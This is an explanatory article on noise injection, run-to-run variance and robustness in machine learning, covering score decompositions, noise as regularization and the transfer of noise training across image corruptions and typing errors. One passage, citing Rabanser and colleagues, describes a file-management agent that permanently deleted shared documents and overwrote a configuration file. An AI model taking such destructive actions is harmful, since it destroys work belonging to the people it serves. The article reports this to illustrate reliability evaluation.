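# Noise injection and run-to-run variance in machine learning: why average scores hide failures

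## What an average score leaves out

Noise injection means deliberately adding random perturbations to a machine-learning model's inputs, internal values, or environment. Researchers inject noise during training to try to make the model sturdier, and during testing to find the point at which it starts to fail. Run-to-run variance is how much a result changes when someone repeats a training run or a test without deliberately changing anything. Injecting noise and measuring run-to-run variance both give developers information that is missing from the usual measure of quality, a single average score over a set of test problems.

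A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers then score the model on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. Both training and testing can involve random choices, such as the starting values of the weights or the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. A run is one complete execution of training or testing.

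### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks. System A always solves the same 90 and never solves the other 10. System B has a 90% chance of solving each task, and every attempt is independent. Both have a mean success rate of 90%. A single run would probably not distinguish them, since B typically solves about 90 tasks too. A second run would show the difference, because A would fail the same 10 tasks and B would fail a mostly different set.

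| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in one run | always 90 | usually 84 to 96 |
| Tasks solved in both of two runs | 90 | 81 on average |
| Tasks solved in at least one of two runs | 90 | 99 on average |
| Tasks solved in every one of ten runs | 90 | 35 on average |

A user would treat the two differently. If A's ten failures have something in common, such as all being invoices in a foreign currency, the user can send those invoices to a person and leave the rest to A. B's failures can't be predicted this way, but its user can retry them if somebody can recognise a right answer. One retry brings B from 90 solved tasks to 99, while A stays at 90 however many attempts it gets. Even without a checker, taking the majority answer of three attempts raises B to about 97.

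Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast between agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools. They prefer the agent whose failures are fixed and identifiable, because developers can target those failures with debugging and guardrails. But which agent is better depends on what the user can check. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example that favors the less predictable model. One model has a 10% chance of answering any question correctly, and another always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The second model's average is five times as high, but with a reliable verifier and enough attempts, the first reaches 100% while the second stays at 50%.

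Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes an agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. If it had had the same 68% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 7 tasks in all eight runs, and it would almost certainly have solved every task at least once. Most of the failures were therefore on tasks the agent never solved, as with A, but it also solved 45 tasks in some runs and not in others, which A never does. Better models may be closer to A, since Wang found that success rates on individual questions cluster more strongly near 0% and 100% as a model's accuracy rises.

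### Cases, runs and conditions

Each test result comes from a particular test case, run and set of conditions, and an average can pool results across all three.

Averaging over all cases can hide a group of people for whom the system never works. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) gives an example in which accuracy for one group is zero, a failure that shows up in a breakdown by group but not in the overall accuracy. The choice of what to average over also matters. A recommender system's score can weight every rating, every user or every item equally, and *Rigor in AI* (2025) points out that these choices may lead to contradictory conclusions about which system is best.

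Running the same task several times shows how consistently a model solves it. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with underspecified instructions, two models each solved 49.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs under one of the test's conditions, but one solved 25.5% of the tasks in all three runs and the other 31.3%. Researchers write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k. Variation between runs of the same task is easy to confuse with variation between cases. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) keeps the kind of office task fixed and changes the records and field values, which tests whether an agent can handle every instance it meets. System A would succeed on every repeat of a task it can solve but could still fail the next instance of the same type.

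Third, an average may pool results from different conditions. A camera system that classifies 98% of clear images correctly and 50% of foggy ones scores 90% on a test set with one foggy image in six. If the foggy images are labeled as foggy, the tester can score them separately. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) did this for seven image-analysis algorithms, comparing their overall scores with their scores for each type of visual artifact. Often the test set has few foggy images or none, and noise injection can supply the missing condition. The tester adds random disturbance of a chosen strength, written σ, and records accuracy separately at each strength.

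### How far a score moves

Suppose nine runs of system B solve 86, 86, 88, 90, 90, 90, 92, 94 and 94 tasks. The mean is 90. The squared distances from the mean add up to 72, and dividing by eight (one fewer than the number of runs, because the mean came from the same nine scores) gives a variance of 9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 3 tasks, and describes how far a single run typically lands from the mean. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, 3/√9 = 1 task.

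With 900 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.1, but the standard deviation would still be about 3. The standard deviation is what matters to somebody who intends to run the system once. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, says that many authors report the standard error because it makes their data look less variable.

Testers with only one run usually compute an error bar from the tasks instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. If answers are either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. A run that solves 90 of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points, whether it came from A or B, so the error bar doesn't help testers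 tell them apart.

What does separate them is a decomposition that Wang applies to language models. Let pᵢ be the chance of success on task i, p̄ the mean of these chances and N the number of tasks. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total variance of a single answer on a randomly chosen task. The first sum measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much results on the same task vary by chance. For A, pᵢ is 1 on ninety tasks and 0 on ten, so the first sum is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second is 0. For B, every pᵢ is 0.9, so the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.09. The total is 0.09 in both cases, and one attempt per task isn't enough to recover how it splits between the two sums.

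A developer can even convert one kind of variance into the other without raising the average score. Language models pick each word at random from weighted candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model takes the likeliest word. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the ordinary setting, differences between questions contribute a variance of 1/12, and chance within a question contributes 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The average is still 50% and repeated runs now agree perfectly, but the variance between questions has tripled to 1/4.

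### Injected noise and nondeterminism

Even temperature zero does not make a system fully repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times at that setting, wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still differed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on how the hardware schedules its work and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the run may then differ too. This unintended random variation is called nondeterminism. Injected noise is added deliberately by an experimenter, who chooses its kind and strength and can switch it off.

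The same study measured consistency by repeating tasks under the same conditions and robustness by changing the conditions. Its consistency score is the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² over the tasks, which would give system A a score of 1 and system B 0.64. Its robustness score is the accuracy when tool calls and other services fail at random with probability 0.2, divided by the accuracy without faults and capped at 1. Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 on robustness, but all of them had low consistency of outcome. The reverse is also possible, since system A could repeat itself perfectly on clean inputs and lose half its successes when the inputs are blurred.

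A system can also be consistently wrong, as A is on its ten failures. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) looked for this in real agents by comparing pairs of runs on the same task. On one measure of agreement, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs scored 0.40. The agents sometimes repeated a failing plan, but their failures varied much more than their successes.

### When the average is enough

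For some uses, the mean is enough. Suppose a system handles N tasks of the same mix as the test, every failure costs the same amount c, and the costs add up. The expected total cost is then N × c × (1 − p̄), which depends on the system only through its mean, p̄. Over 10,000 documents at one dollar per mistake, A and B both have an expected cost of $1,000.

That result assumes only that every failure costs the same. It doesn't require the failures to be independent, but independence keeps the actual bill close to the expected one. If the 10,000 outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the bill is √(10,000 × 0.09) = 30 dollars. If the system instead has a one-in-ten chance of failing on everything at once, the expected cost is still $1,000, but the bill will be either nothing or $10,000.

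The amounts must also be small for whoever pays. The standard rule in decision theory is to maximise expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Money is an imperfect measure of utility because the same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one. The economist Samuelson's 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty* explains that the difference is negligible when the stakes are small enough, so expected money can be used instead.

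Samuelson mainly argued that repetition does not make large stakes safe. A colleague had refused a single coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but offered to take a hundred of them. A hundred tosses make an overall loss very unlikely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proved that a person who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth in the relevant range should also refuse the series. Whelan later showed that people who become less cautious as they grow richer need more wealth before accepting a longer series of such bets. Similarly, as software performs more tasks, its failure rate becomes more predictable, but the largest possible loss keeps growing.

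An average score is not enough for high-stakes use, where errors can do serious harm and some usually do much more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents, both 80% accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate far too low to measure with 100 test tasks.

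Independence is often doubtful too. Thousands of copies of one model share the same weights, so they will all fail the kind of task that A fails. Related test questions show the same dependence on a small scale. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times as large as the usual formula gives.

When one failure ruins the work around it, the harm from separate failures doesn't simply add up. If a job needs ten different tasks in a row to succeed, B finishes it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A finishes it always or never, depending on whether the job includes one of the ten tasks A always fails. A person who reviews each step before it takes effect can keep most failures from doing much harm. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may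 be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

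## How noise added during training changes what a model learns

If a model fails on noisy inputs, a developer can train it on such inputs. Each time an example comes up in training, the computer adds fresh random numbers to the input and leaves the correct answer unchanged. For a linear model, this has the same average effect as training on clean data with a penalty on large weights. For a neural network, it acts approximately like a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the input.

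### Linear regression

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x. Training usually minimises the squared error, (w·x − y)², where y is the correct answer. Suppose the computer adds independent noise εᵢ to each input, with mean 0 and variance σ². The squared error becomes

(w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

The middle term averages to zero because ε does. In (w·ε)², the products of different εᵢ also average to zero, and each wᵢ²εᵢ² averages to σ²wᵢ². Writing E for the average over the noise and ‖w‖² for the sum of the squared weights,

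E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

Minimising the right-hand side is ridge regression. For w = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25 and the penalty is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The result is exact for noise of any size, Gaussian or not.

The penalty favors models that spread their weight over several inputs. Suppose two sensors report the same temperature, and the model has to predict it. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) give identical predictions on clean data, but their penalties are σ² and σ²/2, so training with noise leads the model to average the sensors. The drawback is that the weights shrink. If y = 2x, the average of x² is 1 and σ² is 0.25, training minimises (w − 2)² + 0.25w² and gives w = 1.6, which makes every prediction on clean inputs 20% too small.

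Adding such a penalty is a form of regularization, which developers use mainly to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training examples.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and usually applies a nonlinear function to it, so the output f(x) can curve. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the noisy input:

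f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Here ∇f, the gradient, lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. Putting this into the squared error, averaging over the noise and keeping terms up to σ² gives

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f − y)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f − y)Δf

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ², a measure of curvature. A linear model has ∇f = w and Δf = 0, which gives ridge regression again.

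The slope penalty, σ²‖∇f‖², is never negative and discourages sensitivity to the input. The curvature term, σ²(f − y)Δf, can be negative and has no lower limit, so it's unsafe to minimise directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, argued that it can be dropped. (His formula has an extra factor of ½ on this term, which does not appear in a direct expansion.) Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error predicts the average answer ȳ(x) for each input x. Small noise moves the best function by an amount proportional to σ², so near the optimum f − ȳ is of order σ² and the curvature term, averaged over the answers at x, is of order σ⁴.

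Individual errors can still be large. If 70% of patients with the same test results have a disease, the best prediction is 0.7. The model is 0.3 too low for the patients who have the disease and 0.7 too high for the rest, and these errors average to zero.

Dropping the curvature term leaves the clean error plus σ²‖∇f‖². The second term is a form of Tikhonov regularization, which penalises a function's squared derivatives.

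An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, disagreed, describing the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of regularization. The noise also adds a term that depends on the model's remaining errors, as Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) summarise the objection in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*. A simple case supports An. Suppose y = x² exactly and the inputs are spread evenly over a long range. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, found that a model trained on noisy inputs in effect learns the true function blurred by the noise, which here is x² + σ². Minimising the clean error plus the slope penalty instead gives x² + 2σ², away from the ends of the range. The extra curvature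 term is close to zero at the optimum, but it changes quickly enough there to shift the optimum. Bishop's result is therefore more reliable for the kind of effect noise has than for its exact size.

### Where the approximation fails

The expansion is accurate only for small noise. Suppose the output contains a ripple of wavelength 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−2π²σ²), which the expansion approximates as 1 − 2π²σ². At σ = 0.1 these are 0.82 and 0.80. At σ = 0.5 they are 0.007 and −3.9, so the approximation is useless. The noise has also almost entirely removed the ripple, whether or not it carried information. *Noise Injection*, a theoretical paper by Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, connects Gaussian noise to the heat kernel, which describes how heat spreads. Yuan and colleagues trained networks with noise that has no finite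 variance, for which an expansion in σ² has no meaning.

In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) analysed larger noise in a simplified network with a random, fixed first layer. They found that training on very many noisy copies of each example is equivalent to training on clean data with a different activation function and a ridge penalty that is stronger in some directions than in others. Their proof depends on a conjecture, which they supported with simulations.

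The form of the penalty also depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) explains that, for a general loss, small input noise adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the inputs. For a linear model trained on the absolute error, |w·x − y|, that sum is zero unless the prediction is exactly right. With w = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the noise typically moves a prediction by 0.5. If the prediction is wrong by 5, the increases and decreases in error cancel, so the noise does not penalise the weights.

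Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes and the usual logistic output, Bishop's penalty becomes ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇a‖², where p is the predicted probability and a is the score from which the model computes it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so for the same gradient, the penalty is much larger on cases the classifier is unsure about.

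Early in training, or in a model too simple to represent ȳ(x), the predictions can be far from the average answer. The curvature term can then matter as much as the slope penalty. For example, where the model predicts too high, the term favors a function that bends downward, because averaging such a function over noisy inputs lowers the prediction.

Bishop also assumed a large data set. With few examples and a very flexible network, the function that minimises the noisy squared error predicts an average of the training answers, weighted towards nearby examples. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and Koistinen and Holmstrom discuss its connection to noisy training in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*. If the Gaussian noise is much smaller than the gaps between examples, the function is almost flat around each example and changes abruptly roughly halfway between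 adjacent ones. The model's predictions then barely change when a training example is slightly disturbed, but they can be extremely sensitive to small changes in a new input near one of these jumps.

When the approximation holds, the penalty is often more convenient than the noise. Reed and colleagues point out that noisy training requires presenting the examples many more times, because the noise has to average out. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022), changing the noise level required recomputing the network's internal features, while changing the penalty strength only required rescaling a matrix. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop recommended regularization over noise for most practical applications.

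### Noise in activations, weights and labels

Developers can also add noise to a network's activations (the values its units pass on), its weights, or its training labels (the correct answers in the training data). The table gives the average penalty for squared error in the simplest case. The prediction is v·h, a weighted sum of activations h, in the rows for activations and dropout, and w·x in the other rows.

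| Where the noise goes | Average addition to the squared error | What the model becomes less sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | σ²‖w‖² | small errors in the input |
| Activations | σ²‖v‖² | small errors in the network's internal values |
| Weights | σ²‖x‖² | nothing in a linear model; small errors in the weights of a deeper network |
| Labels | σ² | nothing |
| Dropout, keeping each unit with probability q | ((1 − q)/q) Σ vᵢ²hᵢ² | the loss of any one unit |

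*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) derives a penalty for noise added to activations in deeper networks. The penalty adds up the squared slopes of the output with respect to the values at every noisy layer. The researchers trained some networks with noise and others with the penalty alone, on photographs of house numbers, and the test error followed nearly the same course in both. The penalty was also larger than the terms they had left out, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4. They compared these sizes only at the start of training and over the first 100 steps, so the comparison gives little evidence about a fully trained network.

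Noise in the weights of a linear model adds a penalty of σ²‖x‖², which doesn't depend on w and so can't influence training. In a network with several layers, the penalty is the squared slope of the output with respect to the noisy weights. Training then favors weights for which small errors change the output little, which is useful if the hardware stores weights imprecisely. It is less clear whether weight noise improves accuracy on new examples. In An's simulations, input noise helped with both regression and classification, while weight noise helped only with classification. Jim, Horne and Giles reported in *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks* that a controlled amount of weight noise may help networks that process sequences.

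Label noise with mean zero adds only a constant to the squared error, but random label flips affect a classifier trained on cross-entropy. In a two-class problem with 10% of the labels flipped at random, a case that always belongs to the first class has that label only 90% of the time, so the best prediction for it is 0.9 instead of 1. Label smoothing achieves the same result without randomness by using 0.9 as the target. The model becomes less confident, and a single wrong label has less influence on it.

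Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. If each unit stays on with probability q, dividing the remaining values by q keeps their average unchanged. *On Regularization Properties of Artificial Datasets for Deep Learning* (Antczak, 2019) describes this as multiplicative noise because it multiplies each value by a random number. At q = ½, dropout's penalty is the sum of the units' squared contributions. A prediction of 10 from one unit has a penalty of 100, while the same prediction from ten units contributing 1 each has a penalty of 10. *Neural Network Regularization via Robust Weight Factorization* (2014) notes that dropout has no effect on a unit whose value is already zero. A related method, DropConnect, switches off individual weights. According to *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* (2018), multiplicative noise on weights works like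 the same noise on activations, except that each receiving unit gets its own random draw.

### Larger weights instead of smoother functions

Noise in the activations doesn't always make a network less sensitive to its input. Take a network with one hidden layer, h = Wx, and output v·h. Multiplying W by 10 and dividing v by 10 doesn't change the predictions or their slope with respect to the input. But it reduces the penalty from activation noise, σ²‖v‖², by a factor of 100, because the hidden values are now ten times larger relative to the noise. The same rescaling works with rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

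*Improving the performance of feedforward neural networks by noise injection* claims that noise in hidden units is equivalent to noise in the inputs. The rescaling shows that this can't hold in general, because it leaves the input-noise penalty unchanged. It doesn't reduce the dropout penalty either, because each unit's contribution vᵢhᵢ stays the same.

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) found this growth in weights in practice. They were interested in analog chips, which compute with electrical currents or light and can save energy but make small random errors. In more than 200,000 experiments on small image and speech classifiers, they injected Gaussian noise at all layers or at one layer at a time, and measured the noise level at which accuracy fell halfway to that of random guessing. This level was higher when they trained with noise than when they added it only in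 testing.

Limiting every weight to between −1 and 1 during training lowered the amount of noise that the noisy layers could withstand. In a small network for classifying photographs, the average weight in a noisy layer was 13 to 51 times larger without the limit than with it. These results suggest that the large weights were responsible for much of the robustness.

That network used batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard spread. In these experiments it came after the noise, so it shrank the enlarged signal and the noise together, leaving later layers with values in their usual range and relatively little noise. Without batch normalization, the ratio was only 0.6 to 1.7. Such a network could still rescale its signal this way, but training mostly didn't produce this result. Real chips limit how large signals can be, so robustness that depends on very large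 weights may not carry over to hardware.

Enlarging the weights doesn't protect against multiplicative noise, because the noise grows with the signal. With batch normalization, Borras and colleagues found that some layers tolerated multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰, with accuracy on the photographs falling by no more than 10 percentage points. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, the activations after the noisy layer had split into a group near zero and a group of very large values. Zero times any random number is zero, so the network could carry information in whether a value was zero rather than in its exact size. To check this, the researchers replaced each group with a single value after training, and accuracy barely fell.

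### Letting the network reduce the noise

In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) added a unit that outputs a random number ε and connected it to the next layer through trainable weights u, so that the network could learn to suppress the noise. With small noise of mean zero and large training batches, the main addition to the loss is ½σ²uᵀHu, where σ² is the variance of ε and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the values entering that layer. Training can shrink this penalty by reducing u, which reduces the noise reaching the layer, or by reducing H, which makes the network less sensitive to disturbances there. The researchers switched the noise off for testing.

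Very weak noise had almost no effect. At moderate levels, the noise weights shrank quickly and the network became somewhat more robust. At higher levels, the training error rose sharply and then recovered, which produced the most robust networks but required more training. At even higher levels, the network learned nothing.

Levi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary input noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, scored 91.0% on clean pictures when trained without noise, 91.0% with the extra unit at a moderate noise level, and 89.0% with the unit at a high noise level. Training on noisy pictures reduced accuracy on clean pictures to about 84%, although the two methods performed similarly on pictures as noisy as those used in training. The researchers attribute the drop to the network being unable to turn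 down the noise in its training pictures, so that it has to fit the noise along with the data.

The noise units' advantage was less consistent when networks trained on one set of handwritten digits were tested on another. With noise units at every layer and a high noise level, a convolutional network scored 89.7%, against 83.8% with dropout. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer, scored 83.3% with the noise units and 87.5% with dropout.

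## Which failures noise training reduces

Training with random noise makes a model less sensitive to small random changes in its input. Real inputs may instead be foggy, blurred, misspelled or deliberately misleading, so developers need to know whether training with one disturbance protects against others. An early study of images found no such protection, but a later one found a moderate amount, mostly against corruptions that affect fine detail.

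### From one image corruption to another

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and neural networks recognise distorted photographs. Their materials cover twelve families of distortion, including uniform noise, low contrast and rotation, and about 83,000 human trials, according to *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), which reuses them. They also trained networks on one distortion and tested them on all the others. According to *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on one kind of noise could outperform people on that noise but not on other kinds, whereas human vision coped with many.

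Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a better result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They started with a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on clean photographs and continued its training with Gaussian noise added to half the images in every batch. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 corruptions at five strengths each, rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed (76.1% to 75.9%). Training with speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels, raised the ImageNet-C average to 46.4%.

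Three of the 15 corruptions are pixel noise, and they account for about three-fifths of the gain from training with Gaussian noise. On the other twelve, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The table gives the accuracies in percent, along with those of AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image-processing operations.

| Corruption | No noise training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
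| Pixel noise (average of three kinds) | 27 | 58 | 40 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 48 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 54 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 49 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 40 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 47 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 51 |
| Elastic distortion | 45 | 50 | 52 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 57 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 |

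Training with Gaussian noise helped considerably with glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. It didn't help with brightness or contrast, and it slightly reduced accuracy on fog. It did much worse than AugMix on motion and zoom blur. Across the twelve corruptions outside the noise category, AugMix averaged 50.4%.

Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2018 result mainly to the strength of the noise, since Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger distortions. The training procedure may also have contributed. Rusak and colleagues got better results when they continued training an already trained network with noise than when they trained one from scratch, and they kept half of each batch clean. Ford and colleagues had found only small gains in 2019 after training a different network from scratch with noise on every image. These studies differ in several ways at once,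 so they don't show how much each difference matters.

The two results are also less contradictory than they sound. Geirhos and colleagues looked for human-like general robustness. Rusak and colleagues found an average gain of about five points on unfamiliar corruptions, but their network still misclassified 65% of snowy images. They also chose σ = 0.5 because it did best on ImageNet-C, so the "unseen" corruptions influenced one training setting. This probably inflated the gain only a little, because they had only one number to choose.

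Matching the training noise more closely to the expected noise made transfer to other corruptions worse. When Rusak and colleagues drew σ at random from the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise, accuracy on that corruption was 67% instead of 58%, but average accuracy on the twelve other corruptions fell from 47.1% to 45.2%. They also trained a small network to generate the most harmful noise while the classifier learned to resist it. With independent noise at each pixel, average accuracy on the twelve corruptions was 47.7%. Correlating the noise between neighbouring pixels raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, which the researchers attribute to the noise looking more like snow.

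### Fine detail and broad patterns

Frequency partly explains the uneven gains. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form edges and texture. Independent noise at each pixel adds the same variance, σ², to every wave. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, so the noise hides fine detail first.

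For a linear model, noise training adds a penalty of σ²‖w‖², which favors small weights. Suppose each image contains the correct answer y twice, as a broad pattern of size 10y and as a fine texture of size y. A model can predict y exactly with a weight of 0.1 on the pattern and 0 on the texture, for a penalty of 0.01σ², or with weights of 0 and 1, for a penalty of σ². Noise training therefore favors a model that relies almost entirely on the broad pattern. That model's predictions change little when a blur removes the texture. But if fog changes the broad pattern by an amount d, its prediction moves by about 0.1d, while a model that used only the texture would be unaffected.

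*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that neural networks trained with Gaussian noise were far more robust than ordinary ones to high-frequency disturbances but less robust to those at the lowest frequencies. Earlier tests on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted pictures, had shown that this training helped with all kinds of noise and many blurs but reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast. With the procedure of Rusak and colleagues, accuracy fell by only two points on fog and did not fall on contrast.

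Evidence that adding low-frequency noise helps is mixed. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that Yin and colleagues randomly disturbed the low-frequency waves of training images, which did not improve robustness at low frequencies and reduced accuracy on fog. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports fewer errors at all frequencies after adding individual waves to AugMix's operations. But the test images in that comparison also contained added waves, so the result shows robustness to a disturbance the network had trained on and may not apply to real fog.

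Adversarial training, in which a model learns from small input changes chosen to cause errors, has the same weakness more severely. Rusak and colleagues tested one such network, which was 4.6% accurate on fog, against 49.1% for a comparable network with ordinary training. On low contrast, the accuracies were 9.3% and 42.8%, respectively.

Training with Gaussian noise gave some protection against adversarial perturbations, raising accuracy under one weak attack from 18.1% to 28.1%. An adversarially trained network scored 58.5% under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean images was only 60.5%, about 15 points lower than that of the network trained with noise.

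### Other tasks and other kinds of noise

Ferianc and colleagues compared more than ten kinds of training noise on images, text and tables of numbers. For each kind, they tried 50 combinations of settings, then trained three networks with the best combination. No kind was best on every task. AugMix and the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping images worked best for image classification, and in some cases halved the error on CIFAR-10. Dropout and label smoothing were among the best for text. Gaussian noise in the weights, activations or inputs was the most useful for predicting a number from a table.

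The researchers then tested the image and table models on corrupted data. In image classification, the noise methods that did best on clean images mostly did best on corrupted ones too. The rank correlation between the two orderings (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) averaged 0.86 for error rate but only 0.50 for calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When models predicted numbers from tables, the correlation for error averaged 0.51 and was negative on one data set, so a developer who chose a noise method by its results on clean data could choose badly.

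DropConnect, dropout and Gaussian input noise did best on the disturbed tables for that task. The researchers disturbed the tables by adding or multiplying random noise or by setting values to zero, which is close to what these methods do in training. There is better evidence that AugMix helps with changes unlike those used in training. It ranked about as well on black-and-white sketches as on corrupted photographs, although sketches differ from photographs much more than its training images do.

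### Typing errors and speech transcripts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If a typing error turns a familiar word into an unfamiliar string, the tokenizer, the software that divides the text, breaks it into several unrelated pieces. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested five families of tokenizers and found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. A model that reads single characters avoids this splitting. When a tenth of the characters were changed, one such model kept 70% of its original score on judging whether sentences have similar meanings, compared with 49% to 55% for three models that read larger pieces.

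Tao and colleagues then added random character changes during instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model learns from examples of requests and good answers. They compared this with the same tuning on clean text, using two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and two tasks. Each cell of the table shows the accuracy in percent after clean tuning, followed by the accuracy after tuning with noise.

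| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters changed | 20% changed | 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, news topics | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5 billion weights, sentiment | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| 7 billion weights, news topics | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| 7 billion weights, sentiment | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

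The researchers emphasise the gains of 13 and 19 points at the highest noise level. Accuracy on clean text was essentially unchanged, as they describe it, in two of the four rows. In the other two, noise training lowered accuracy by three or four points on clean text and also lowered it when 10% or 20% of the characters were wrong. In those rows it helped only at 30%, a level at which text is hard to read.

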